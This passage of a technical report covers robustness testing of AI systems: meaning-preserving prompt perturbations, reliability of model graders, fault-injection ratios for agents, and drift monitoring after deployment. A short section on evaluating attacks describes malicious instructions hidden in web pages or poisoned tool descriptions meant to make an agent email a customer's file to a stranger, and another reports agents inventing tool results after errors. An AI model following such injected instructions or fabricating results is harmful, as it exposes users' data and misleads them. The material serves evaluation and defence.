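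| Automated car | Vehicle cutting in during rain at a closing speed of 40 km/h | Simulator for the full range, track for cases near the limit, road for overall behaviour | Collisions | None when the time to collision is above 1.18 seconds |

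## Protocols for language models and AI agents

Changing two characters in a question can change its meaning, whereas fog does not change the speed limit on a road sign. A language model can also word a correct answer in many ways, so the evaluator needs a grader, often another model, to decide which answers are right. Tests of language models therefore need to check that the perturbation preserved the meaning and that the grader treats normal and perturbed cases alike.

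CheckList (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early protocol for text, borrows ideas from software testing. Each test suite is a grid that pairs abilities, such as handling negation, with three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests check that the answer stays the same after a change that should not affect it, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. Directional tests check that the answer changes in the expected direction, for instance when a tester adds a positive phrase to a review. The protocol works well for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. With a chatbot, the evaluator first has to decide whether two differently worded replies count as the same answer.

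### Five ways to change a question but keep its meaning

The table shows five changes to the question "A train leaves at 14:35 and takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" The train arrives at 15:25 in every version.

| Change | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "If a 50-minute train journey starts at 14:35, when does it end?" | The new wording drops a condition or gives away part of the answer |
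| Typing errors | "A train laeves at 14:35 and takes 50 mintues. When does it arrive?" | An error in a number, such as 14:53, changes the correct answer |
| Reordering | "When does the train arrive? It leaves at 14:35 and takes 50 minutes." | In a story, a new order can change which event came first |
| Format | The same question, plus "Use the 12-hour clock." | The grader accepts "15:25" but rejects "3:25 pm" |
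| Language | "Ein Zug fährt um 14:35 Uhr ab und braucht 50 Minuten. Wann kommt er an?" | The translation is wrong, or the model knows less German |

Changing the language is a special case because even a perfect translation tests an additional skill, and the new language may be outside the domain of use, as Austrian German was for the speech recogniser.

Some format changes also give the model more room to reason. For example, one of the five prompt variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) changes the format by asking the model to think step by step. A different score may therefore reflect the extra reasoning rather than the new format.

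The severity of typing errors can be measured as the share of words that contain one. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used shares of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, with one error in each selected word. Researchers usually write their own code for text perturbations, and small differences between versions make results hard to compare, according to *perturber* (2026), which offers a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations.

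### Checking that the meaning survived

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. A language model checked 100 cases for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. For the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and deleted words, three experts also checked 35 cases per combination. All the crucial information survived in 99.8 per cent of the judged cases.

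Tests that add typing errors to prompts need a separate check for changed numbers. Zhu and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters in some of the words of school mathematics problems that models had originally solved. When a swap hit a number, the answer became wrong 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. Some of these failures are errors in the test, because swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that solved the new problem correctly would still be marked wrong. The evaluator can avoid this by having the program that adds the typing errors leave digits unchanged.

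A stricter approach is to discard every doubtful item. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect first, excluded a rewording if either of two model judges rejected it on any criterion. The researchers did not repair rejected items or select items based on the tested models' answers, so they could not favour rewordings that gave the result they wanted.

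A severity scale for rewording can also include other kinds of change. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98 per cent on unaltered questions to 65 per cent at the highest of five levels. Accuracy declined gently up to level 4, but level 5 includes questions with impossible premises, on which every model failed almost completely. The sharp fall is therefore evidence of how the model handles unanswerable questions, but only weak evidence of how it handles stronger rewording.

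### How much wording affects recent models

Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Spelling and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
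| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change in its group, measured in a single run, so chance probably inflated it somewhat. Even so, spelling and spacing errors lowered all eight models' scores by at least six points, while paraphrasing lowered six models' scores by less than one point. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and suggest that this may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, the small losses in the last column are weak evidence of how models handle the odd phrasings that people produce.

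GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in these tests, but more reasoning may not help. Zhu and colleagues introduced neighbouring-key typos into 10 per cent of words. GPT-5.4's average score across four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent with reasoning set to high. The samples were small, so the difference between the two settings is less certain than the drop in both.

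Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the way models split text into tokens. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, whereas a filler such as "um" leaves the other words intact. On the mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5 per cent on clean text, 84.0 per cent with fillers and 56.9 per cent with swapped characters. The location of the errors also matters. In another test across four models, errors lowered scores by 21 points when they were in the relevant part of a problem and by 2.5 points when they were in an irrelevant sentence. An evaluator should therefore draw several random sets of errors for each question.

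Correcting misspelled text before a model answers questions about it may reduce the model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues had a small Llama model correct passages first, its accuracy fell from 73 to 13 per cent because it rewrote information that the questions depended on. Tests of a product that corrects spelling automatically have to include that step.

Other researchers found little effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports no statistically reliable shift in any of four models across 262 reworded questions. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories about a user, rewording changed one failure rate from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The test used only 50 items, so the larger change is a net difference of four items.

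Results from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give developers a reason to measure robustness separately from accuracy. On a set of film reviews, every model they tested classified 95 to 97 per cent correctly, but gave the same answer across all 24 variants for only 81 to 94 per cent. A developer who saw only the accuracy would not know that up to 19 per cent of reviews received conflicting labels. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness may deserve less separate measurement because it rises with accuracy, but they tested no closed models.

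The evidence on whether perturbations change model rankings is also mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of the models in 63 per cent of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models and found that paraphrasing left their order largely intact. Paraphrasing was the mildest perturbation for most models in *Brittlebench*, which may explain much of the difference. Models with nearly equal scores also change order more easily than models with scores far apart.

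### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Models' answers vary between identical runs, so some would change even if the wording did not. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original problem but fails the variant. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of solving each version would flip on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of pairs on average, even if the rewording had no effect.

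Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *pᵢ* be the share of wordings of question *i* that the model answers correctly:

Total variance = variance of *pᵢ* across questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The first part of the variance reflects the difficulty of the questions, and the second reflects changes between wordings of the same question. A model that solves half the questions in every wording and the rest in none scores 50 per cent and has a total variance of 0.25, all from difficulty. A model that solves every question in half its wordings has the same score and total variance, but all the variance comes from the wording.

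The second part made up as much as half of the total for some models. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because each case was run only once and the figure may include chance variation. An accurate model can also have a high share. For example, if a model answers 100 questions in ten wordings each and makes ten errors, all on different questions, it is right 99 per cent of the time, but wording accounts for 91 per cent of its variance. A report that gives the share therefore needs to give the accuracy too.

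The evaluator should run every wording, normal and perturbed, several times to account for chance variation. The normal and perturbed runs should be mixed in the same session, because providers can change a hosted model without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with the same prompt and harness, answered 61 of 68 questions correctly in March 2026 and 67 in April.

### When another model grades the answers

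A poor scoring method can make a model seem more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2, a small Google model, on science questions using 12 prompt templates. Under a conventional scoring method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the researchers instead had a model read each answer and compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

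Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of scoring. They had people mark 600 answers from each of six benchmarks, and these marks agreed closely with the model grader's. But by the same marks, only 73 per cent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52 per cent on the hardest benchmark. The average score was steady because gains and losses largely cancelled out, but a user who changes the template can still get a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly.

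Model graders are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same grading tasks with five versions of the instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. When the instructions stayed the same, the models' repeated verdicts had a kappa of 0.89. Rewording the instructions reduced the models' average to 0.40 according to the results table, or 0.24 according to the text, while people who received the different versions reached 0.80. Rewording sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead.

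The contrast with Hua and colleagues is partly due to the type of question the grader had to answer. Their grader received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, agreement was 0.69 when graders judged whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, but 0.26 when they judged the general quality of a dialogue. Graders in a robustness test should therefore make narrow decisions, and a program should check answers that have a standard form. Hua and colleagues got equally stable results for mathematics from a program that recognises equivalent expressions.

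Grading errors can also create an apparent drop in performance. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly whether or not they contain typing errors, but replies more informally when they do. If the grader rejects 2 per cent of the correct normal replies and 8 per cent of the correct informal ones, measured accuracy falls from 88.2 to 82.8 per cent. This 5.4-point drop is due entirely to grading errors.

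Validation can catch this if it covers both conditions:

1. Fix the grader's model, instructions and reference answers before the test.
2. Have at least two people mark a random sample of normal and perturbed replies, without telling them which is which.
3. Calculate the grader's rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance separately for each condition.
4. Grade the sample again with reworded instructions, and check whether the verdict on the system changes.

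If the verdict changes from one version of the instructions to another, combining the grades from several versions gives a more stable result. Subasic and colleagues got 86 per cent of the benefit of combining all five versions for about twice the cost of using one.

### Three ratios for AI agents

An agent's result also depends on the tools it calls, so evaluators can perturb the tools as well as the instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define three measures of robustness. *A*₀ is the share of tasks that the agent completes under normal conditions, and the other accuracies come from repeating the tasks under a perturbation:

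Fault robustness = min(*A*(faults) / *A*₀, 1)

Environment robustness = min(*A*(changed formats) / *A*₀, 1)

Prompt robustness = min(*A*(reworded instructions) / *A*₀, 1)

To test fault robustness, a program intercepts the agent's tool calls and injects faults into 20 per cent of them. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90 per cent of the faults, and the rest are truncated, malformed or empty results.

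To test environment robustness, another program changes the form of the data and the tools but keeps the content. In a flight record, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". The program also renames the tools' parameters, then translates the names back before each call is executed.

To test prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues have GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. The only automatic filter they describe removes versions shorter than ten characters, so some versions that change the difficulty of the task get through. In one of their examples, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions Paris by name, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

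They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used the remaining 26. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The paper does not specify the number of runs with faults or changed formats.

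Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench for robustness to faults and changed formats, and high on GAIA. Prompt robustness varied much more. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

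They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewording. The fault program offers a simpler explanation. According to its published code, it retries a selected call up to three times before the agent notices anything, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

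or about 2 per cent. In a task with ten calls, the chance of meeting any fault is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or 19 per cent. Even an agent that failed every time it met a fault would score about 0.81. If the agent repeats a failed call, that call has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding. Rewording, by contrast, affects every task, so the results do not show that agents handle faults better than rewording of similar severity.

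### When the weaker agent gets the better ratio

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks with and without tool faults.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy under faults | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Performance drop | 2 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Failures per 100 tasks under faults | 62 | 20 |

A customer who needs tasks done would choose the strong agent, which completes more than twice as many under faults, even though the weak agent has the better ratio. The ratio is still useful to the strong agent's developer, because it shows that the agent loses a ninth of its successes under faults. A report should therefore give the ratio and both accuracies.

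The ratio is also coarse when there are few tasks. With 26 tasks, each is worth 3.8 percentage points, and an agent that normally completes 20 gets a ratio of 0.95 if it fails one of them. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it slightly downward. If a perturbation has no effect and chance produces ratios of 0.95 and 1.05 equally often, the capped values average 0.975. The report should therefore include the uncapped ratio, its confidence interval, and the numbers of tasks and runs.

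Average accuracy also does not show whether an agent completes the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both average 90 per cent. If one always completes the same tasks, it will complete 90 per cent of them five times in a row. If the other has an independent 90 per cent chance on every task in each run, it will do so for only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency separately by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04. Because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, this figure should be reported alongside accuracy.

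### Faults that an agent may not notice

A timeout comes with an error message, but a truncated list of search results may look complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent results even after an error message, and points out that a silent failure gives them no error to react to. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, truncated and empty results made up 7 per cent of faults, or roughly one in every 700 tool calls.

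To trace a failure to a particular fault, *AgentCheck* (2026) runs an agent with its real tools, then repeats the run, changing only one tool response. The two runs are equivalent to a matched pair of images. A developer can then change the agent and test it against the same fault.

How a test result should be interpreted also depends on whether the agent could have noticed the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) injected four kinds of false information into 1,191 runs on τ-bench. In one kind, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it has not. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation before it tells the customer that the change went through.

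In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information, and evidence against it appeared at some point in the run. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. An agent that ignores evidence needs a different remedy from one that never looks for it. He et al. recommend reporting the timing of the evidence before interpreting a result as a failure to heed it. The two failures are equally bad for a customer with the wrong flight, so the report should also include the overall rate.

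A larger model is not necessarily more robust. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports 1,350 runs with two gpt-oss models, in which the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score under faults than the smaller one. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' tests, however, the larger gpt-oss model was much more consistent than the smaller one when questions were reworded. Results for reworded questions may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent handles broken tools.

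### Measuring resistance to malicious instructions

Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, which need separate measurement. An attacker can hide a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool description. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, but this figure means little without the list of attempts, the number of tries and the definition of success.

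Suppose an evaluator sets 20 malicious goals, such as getting an agent to email a customer's file to a stranger, and tries each one ten times. In 60 of the 200 attempts the agent writes that it will comply, in 40 it calls the tool needed to carry out the goal, and in 25 it achieves the goal. The attack success rate is 30, 20 or 12.5 per cent, depending on which of these outcomes is defined as success. The evaluator can get the last two counts from the tool-call logs and the final state of the test system, without using a model grader.

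Even the count of 25 files is ambiguous. The attacker achieves all 20 goals within ten tries if the successes are spread over every goal, but only 15 per cent of them if the successes all belong to three goals. The evaluator should therefore report success per attempt and per goal, along with the attack budget.

Attack success rates also depend on which agent is tested. *AgentCheck* cites a rate of 72.8 per cent for poisoned tool descriptions in MCPTox, another benchmark, but that figure is for the most susceptible agent, not a typical one. The evaluator also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the same defences switched on, because an agent could resist this attack every time by refusing to send any email.

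### Whether the perturbations are too mild

One objection to these benchmarks is that agents face harsher conditions in real work. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the faults and format changes they tested cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice. They did not test agents on a reorganised database, a new version of a tool's interface or a changed document layout.

The objection is stronger for longer tasks. At the same fault rate of 2.1 per cent, the chance of at least one fault is 19 per cent for an agent that makes ten tool calls and 88 per cent for one that makes 100. In real outages, a tool may also stay down for an hour, so retrying does not help. A ratio near 1 on short tasks with brief faults is therefore weak evidence about long tasks with lasting faults.

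Problems can also occur together. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* cites an earlier benchmark in which an agent designed to reflect on its mistakes was less robust than a simpler one under combined stress. A developer who assumed that reflection helps agents recover would have chosen the less robust design for those conditions.

However, not every benchmark is too mild. Zhu and colleagues' highest severity puts an error into three words out of ten, which is more than most people make, and it cut the average accuracy of four small models from 74 per cent to below 40. A better criticism is that benchmarks often do not state how their severity relates to actual use. A developer with an existing product can base the severity on its logs, by counting how often each tool fails, how long the failures last and how many calls a task needs. The test can then reproduce those conditions, and a second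 test can repeat the worst outage on record.

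## Monitoring robustness after deployment

A robustness test covers one version of a system under the conditions at the time of testing. After release, a hospital may buy a new scanner, the developer may retrain the model, and a supplier may replace a software library. Attackers can also study the released system and find attacks that the testers did not try.

Test results go out of date at very different rates. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns that this figure does not predict how many pathology products will get worse. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. But in *Reliably Detecting Model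 Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and found little or no loss of performance in later years.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Drift can change the distribution of inputs, the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or both. If *X* is the input and *Y* the correct output, the distribution of inputs is P(*X*) and the relation is P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of each output for a given input. The relation can change, for example, when doctors adopt new treatment guidelines and patients with the same measurements as before start to have different outcomes.

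Researchers often call a change in P(*Y*|*X*) "real drift" and a change in P(*X*) alone "virtual drift", although *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that "virtual drift" has had several meanings. Virtual drift can also increase errors. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 2 per cent of signs by day and 10 per cent at night. If the share of night images rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the overall error rate rises from 3.6 to 6 per cent, even though the meanings of the signs are unchanged.

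The data alone may not show why it has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers are listening less, in which case more of them cancel and the company may need to retrain the model. It can also fall because a database fault replaces some activity counts with zeros. Cancellations do not rise in that case, and the company should repair the database.

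### What to log and what to compare it with

For each case, a useful log records the time, the exact versions of the model and surrounding software, the settings, the output, any technical error and any user correction. It also records the input, or a summary such as an image's brightness if privacy rules forbid keeping the image. The developer adds the correct answer when it becomes known. Logging the attributes that define the domain of use, such as visibility, lets the developer see how often people use the system outside that domain.

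The developer needs a set of reference data that should stay fixed, made up of labelled cases from validation or from an early period of good performance. If the developer compares each month only with the previous one, an error rate that rises by 0.2 percentage points a month may never trigger an alarm, although it rises by 2.4 points in a year.

A random sample of current cases gives a fair estimate of overall performance but may contain little evidence about robustness. If 5 per cent of images show fog, a sample of 400 contains about 20 foggy ones, which is enough to detect only a very large rise in errors. The developer can label an extra 200 foggy images and report their error rate separately.

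### A test for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical attribute, such as brightness, in the reference data and the new data. For every possible value, the program calculates the share of each dataset at or below that value, and takes the largest gap between the two shares, *D*. With *n* new cases and *m* reference cases, it raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level if

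*D* > 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

For 400 new images and 10,000 reference images, the limit is 0.069. If 30 per cent of the reference images but 42 per cent of this month's are darker than a certain level, the gap is at least 0.12 and the alarm goes off. The cause may just be shorter days. The test can also miss a change in how conditions combine, for instance if fog starts to occur mostly at dusk but the overall amounts of fog and dusk stay the same.

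Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily samples from a set of census records that did not change. The population stability index (PSI), which compares how a sample and a reference set are distributed across ten bins, is commonly used in industry with an alarm limit of 0.2. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The fixed limit ignores sample size, but with ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* for a sample of *n* cases. For 50 cases, that is 0.18, close to the alarm limit.

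The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 60 on average. This looks too low, because 14 independent tests a day at the 5 per cent level, one for each attribute, should raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's software had probably corrected for the number of attributes. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), also gave few false alarms but missed almost every shift in age that Singh introduced, so a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that a method works unless its detection rate is also measured.

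### Choosing an alarm limit for errors

Suppose a system had an error rate of 5 per cent in validation, and the developer labels 400 cases a month. A one-sided limit with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm lies at

0.05 + 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.068

or 6.8 per cent, so 28 errors trigger an alarm. If the true rate rises to 8 per cent, the first monthly check catches it about four times in five. But over a year of 12 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent, even if nothing changes. The developer can raise the limit, label more cases, or do both.

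| Labelled cases a month | Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a rise to 8% in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.8% | 46% | About four in five |
| 400 | 7.9% | 5% | About half |
| 1,600 | 6.4% | 5% | About 99 in 100 |

Monthly checks treat each month separately and are slow to catch a small but lasting rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists earlier proposals to use such charts for medical AI. In this example, the developer could update the sum each month with

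*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − 23)

where *e*ₜ is the number of errors in month *t*. The figure of 23 lies halfway between the normal 20 errors and the 26 expected at an error rate of 6.5 per cent. If five months bring 25, 26, 27, 25 and 26 errors, none reaches the monthly limit of 28, but the sum goes from 2 to 5, 9, 11 and 14. With an alarm above 12, the chart catches the rise in the fifth month.

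By a standard approximation, this chart would raise a false alarm about once in 15 years and catch a lasting rise to 6.5 per cent after about five months on average. A monthly limit with similarly rare false alarms would take seven or eight months to catch the same rise.

Crossing the alarm limit suggests that the system has become worse than it was, while crossing the pass threshold means that it is no longer good enough. If the pass threshold is 9 per cent and the alarm limit is below 7 per cent, a month with 7 per cent errors calls for an investigation but not for withdrawal.

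### When correct answers arrive late

Many systems get no prompt feedback. As Leest and colleagues point out, a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after the lending decision. If labels take three months to arrive, an alarm in June reflects how the system performed in March. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) therefore describes error-based monitoring as better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time use. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

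Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests a control sample for such cases. In its example, a company uses an AI system to recommend employees for promotion, but still assesses some employees by the old manual procedure and compares the results. The comparison measures agreement between the system and the personnel department, which may itself choose badly, so it can detect changes more reliably than errors.

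Developers can also estimate performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to the kinds of reference cases that have become more common. For the sign classifier, it would combine the known error rates of 2 and 10 per cent with the new share of night images and correctly estimate an overall error rate of 6 per cent. But if dirt on the lens has raised the night error rate to 20 per cent, the true overall rate is 11 per cent, and the estimate can miss the increase.

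Leest and colleagues tested this weakness on the music service. When they simulated a real fall in customers' activity, importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01, whereas assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. When they simulated the database fault, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by only 0.09. Another method, optimal transport, was off by only 0.05 after the database fault but by 0.41 after the fall in activity. With both changes at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

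Methods that estimate performance without labels cannot detect a change in the correct outputs if the inputs look the same as before, because the data they use has not changed. A developer who relies on these estimates still needs to label a small random sample from time to time.

### How well drift alarms predict a loss of performance

An alarm that a system's inputs have shifted is weak evidence that its performance has got worse. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of 428 attributes had shifted between the first and second half of the data, yet the fraud model showed no consistent loss of performance. Leest and colleagues cite two earlier studies of machine learning in companies as evidence that drift measures correlate weakly with lost performance.

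Alarms that monitor inputs can also miss a drop in performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs similar to an older test set but on which classifiers do worse. Given 50 unlabelled photographs, a version of MMD raised the alarm in 5 per cent of trials, below even the 10 per cent false-alarm rate the researchers had allowed. Their own method, D3M, raised it in 74 per cent of trials, and another method, Detectron, in 83 per cent.

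D3M samples many plausible variants of the model's last layer and counts how often their predictions disagree with the model's. More disagreement than on familiar data suggests that the model's predictions are unreliable. D3M also rarely raised an alarm on the hospital records, where performance had hardly changed. It was less reliable on a small heart-disease dataset, where its detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69 per cent but varied widely between runs.

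*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports a much closer link. When the researchers added noise to 26 models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, the change in their internal representations had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. But more noise increases both, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary drift, much of which is harmless.

For language models, measures of quality that need no labels can rise while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this for two such measures when a growing dialogue replaced fresh prompts. A third measure, the consistency of the answers, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy was gone.

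Input tests are still useful because they are fast. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasts, alarms based on errors took 12 days to identify drift, while input tests took six but gave more false alarms. A developer can use an input alarm to decide which new cases to label first, then use the errors on those cases to decide whether the system needs changing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests directly for an excessive loss of performance while limiting the rate of false alarms.

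### Responding to an alarm

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop limits in advance. Crossing them should lead to an investigation, escalation, a supervised update or, if patients are at risk, suspension. The review treats retraining as one option after staff have found the cause, not as an automatic response. Retraining on data from a broken database, for example, would build the fault into the model.

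Automatic retraining can also make a model worse. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) simulated models that learn continuously and restart from scratch at every drift alarm. Alarms clearly helped when the drift was severe, as when the correct labels swapped places. But in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with more errors, because each false alarm made the model discard what it had learned. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that accuracy can be high despite many false alarms, so the harm probably depends on what the system does after each one.

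Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining when an alarm detects drift. In Dasari's simulations, each model could retrain only 5 to 20 times. When models stayed frozen between retrainings, scheduled retraining beat alarm-triggered retraining after both sudden and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. One kind of alarm used most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began, and the other missed gradual drift. Alarms did better when conditions alternated between two states. All these alarms received correct labels immediately, and would probably have done worse with delayed labels. Retraining did not stop the decline of the fraud detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, although retrained versions scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than the original.

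Some events call for a new test even without an alarm. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists retraining and changes to the decision threshold and input mapping. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds changes in scanner, staining, workflow and software. This table extends their lists.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The whole original protocol |
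| Changed decision threshold | Error rates at the new setting, for each subgroup |
| New camera, scanner or data source | Labelled cases from the new source |
| New chip, library or number format | Normal and perturbed cases, against the original thresholds |
| New method of attack | An attack adapted to the system, within the stated budget |
| Use outside the described domain | The new conditions, or the safeguard that should exclude them |

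Ordinary monitoring rarely reveals attacks. If ten attacks succeed among a million requests, the error rate hardly changes, and a monthly sample of 400 requests would almost certainly contain none of them. The developer therefore also has to repeat the attack tests as attack methods improve and search the logs for signs such as many nearly identical requests.

### The draft standard's rules for operation

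ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical tests requires an organisation to regularly collect data representative of the system's use and to check robustness on that data against the same thresholds as in validation. This prevents a developer from relaxing the thresholds as the system becomes less robust. The organisation must decide how often to check based on its risk assessment, with high-risk uses checked more often. If it plans a full re-evaluation, for instance halfway through the product's life, it must repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain have changed.

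The draft gives no minimum frequency or sample size, so one company could follow it with 50 cases a year and another with 5,000 a week.

The draft requires tests on both the new and the previous data distribution for a network that keeps learning. Suppose a camera system learns from winter images and improves from 88 to 94 per cent on them, but falls from 96 to 90 per cent on summer images. A test on winter images alone would show only the improvement. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

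A drop in performance on old data isn't always a fault, however. If new guidelines have changed the recommended treatment, a medical system should stop giving the old answers, and the developer has to relabel the old cases before using them as a test.

AESIA's guide to robustness (2025) extends its advice on continual learning to models that a developer retrains from time to time. Its guide to monitoring warns of a feedback loop in the promotion example. If the company promotes employees whom the system favours and the next version learns from those promotions, the system becomes more confident in its original preference. The system's measured accuracy may rise as a result. Training on decisions that experts made without the system helps to break the loop.

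### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that uses a language model over the internet may not know when it changes, because the provider can replace the model, its system prompt, its safety filters or the hardware while keeping the same product name. Claude Opus 4.6 gave six more correct answers in April 2026 than in March, which may reflect such a change. If six answers went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 32. The evidence is weaker if some answers also went from right to wrong.

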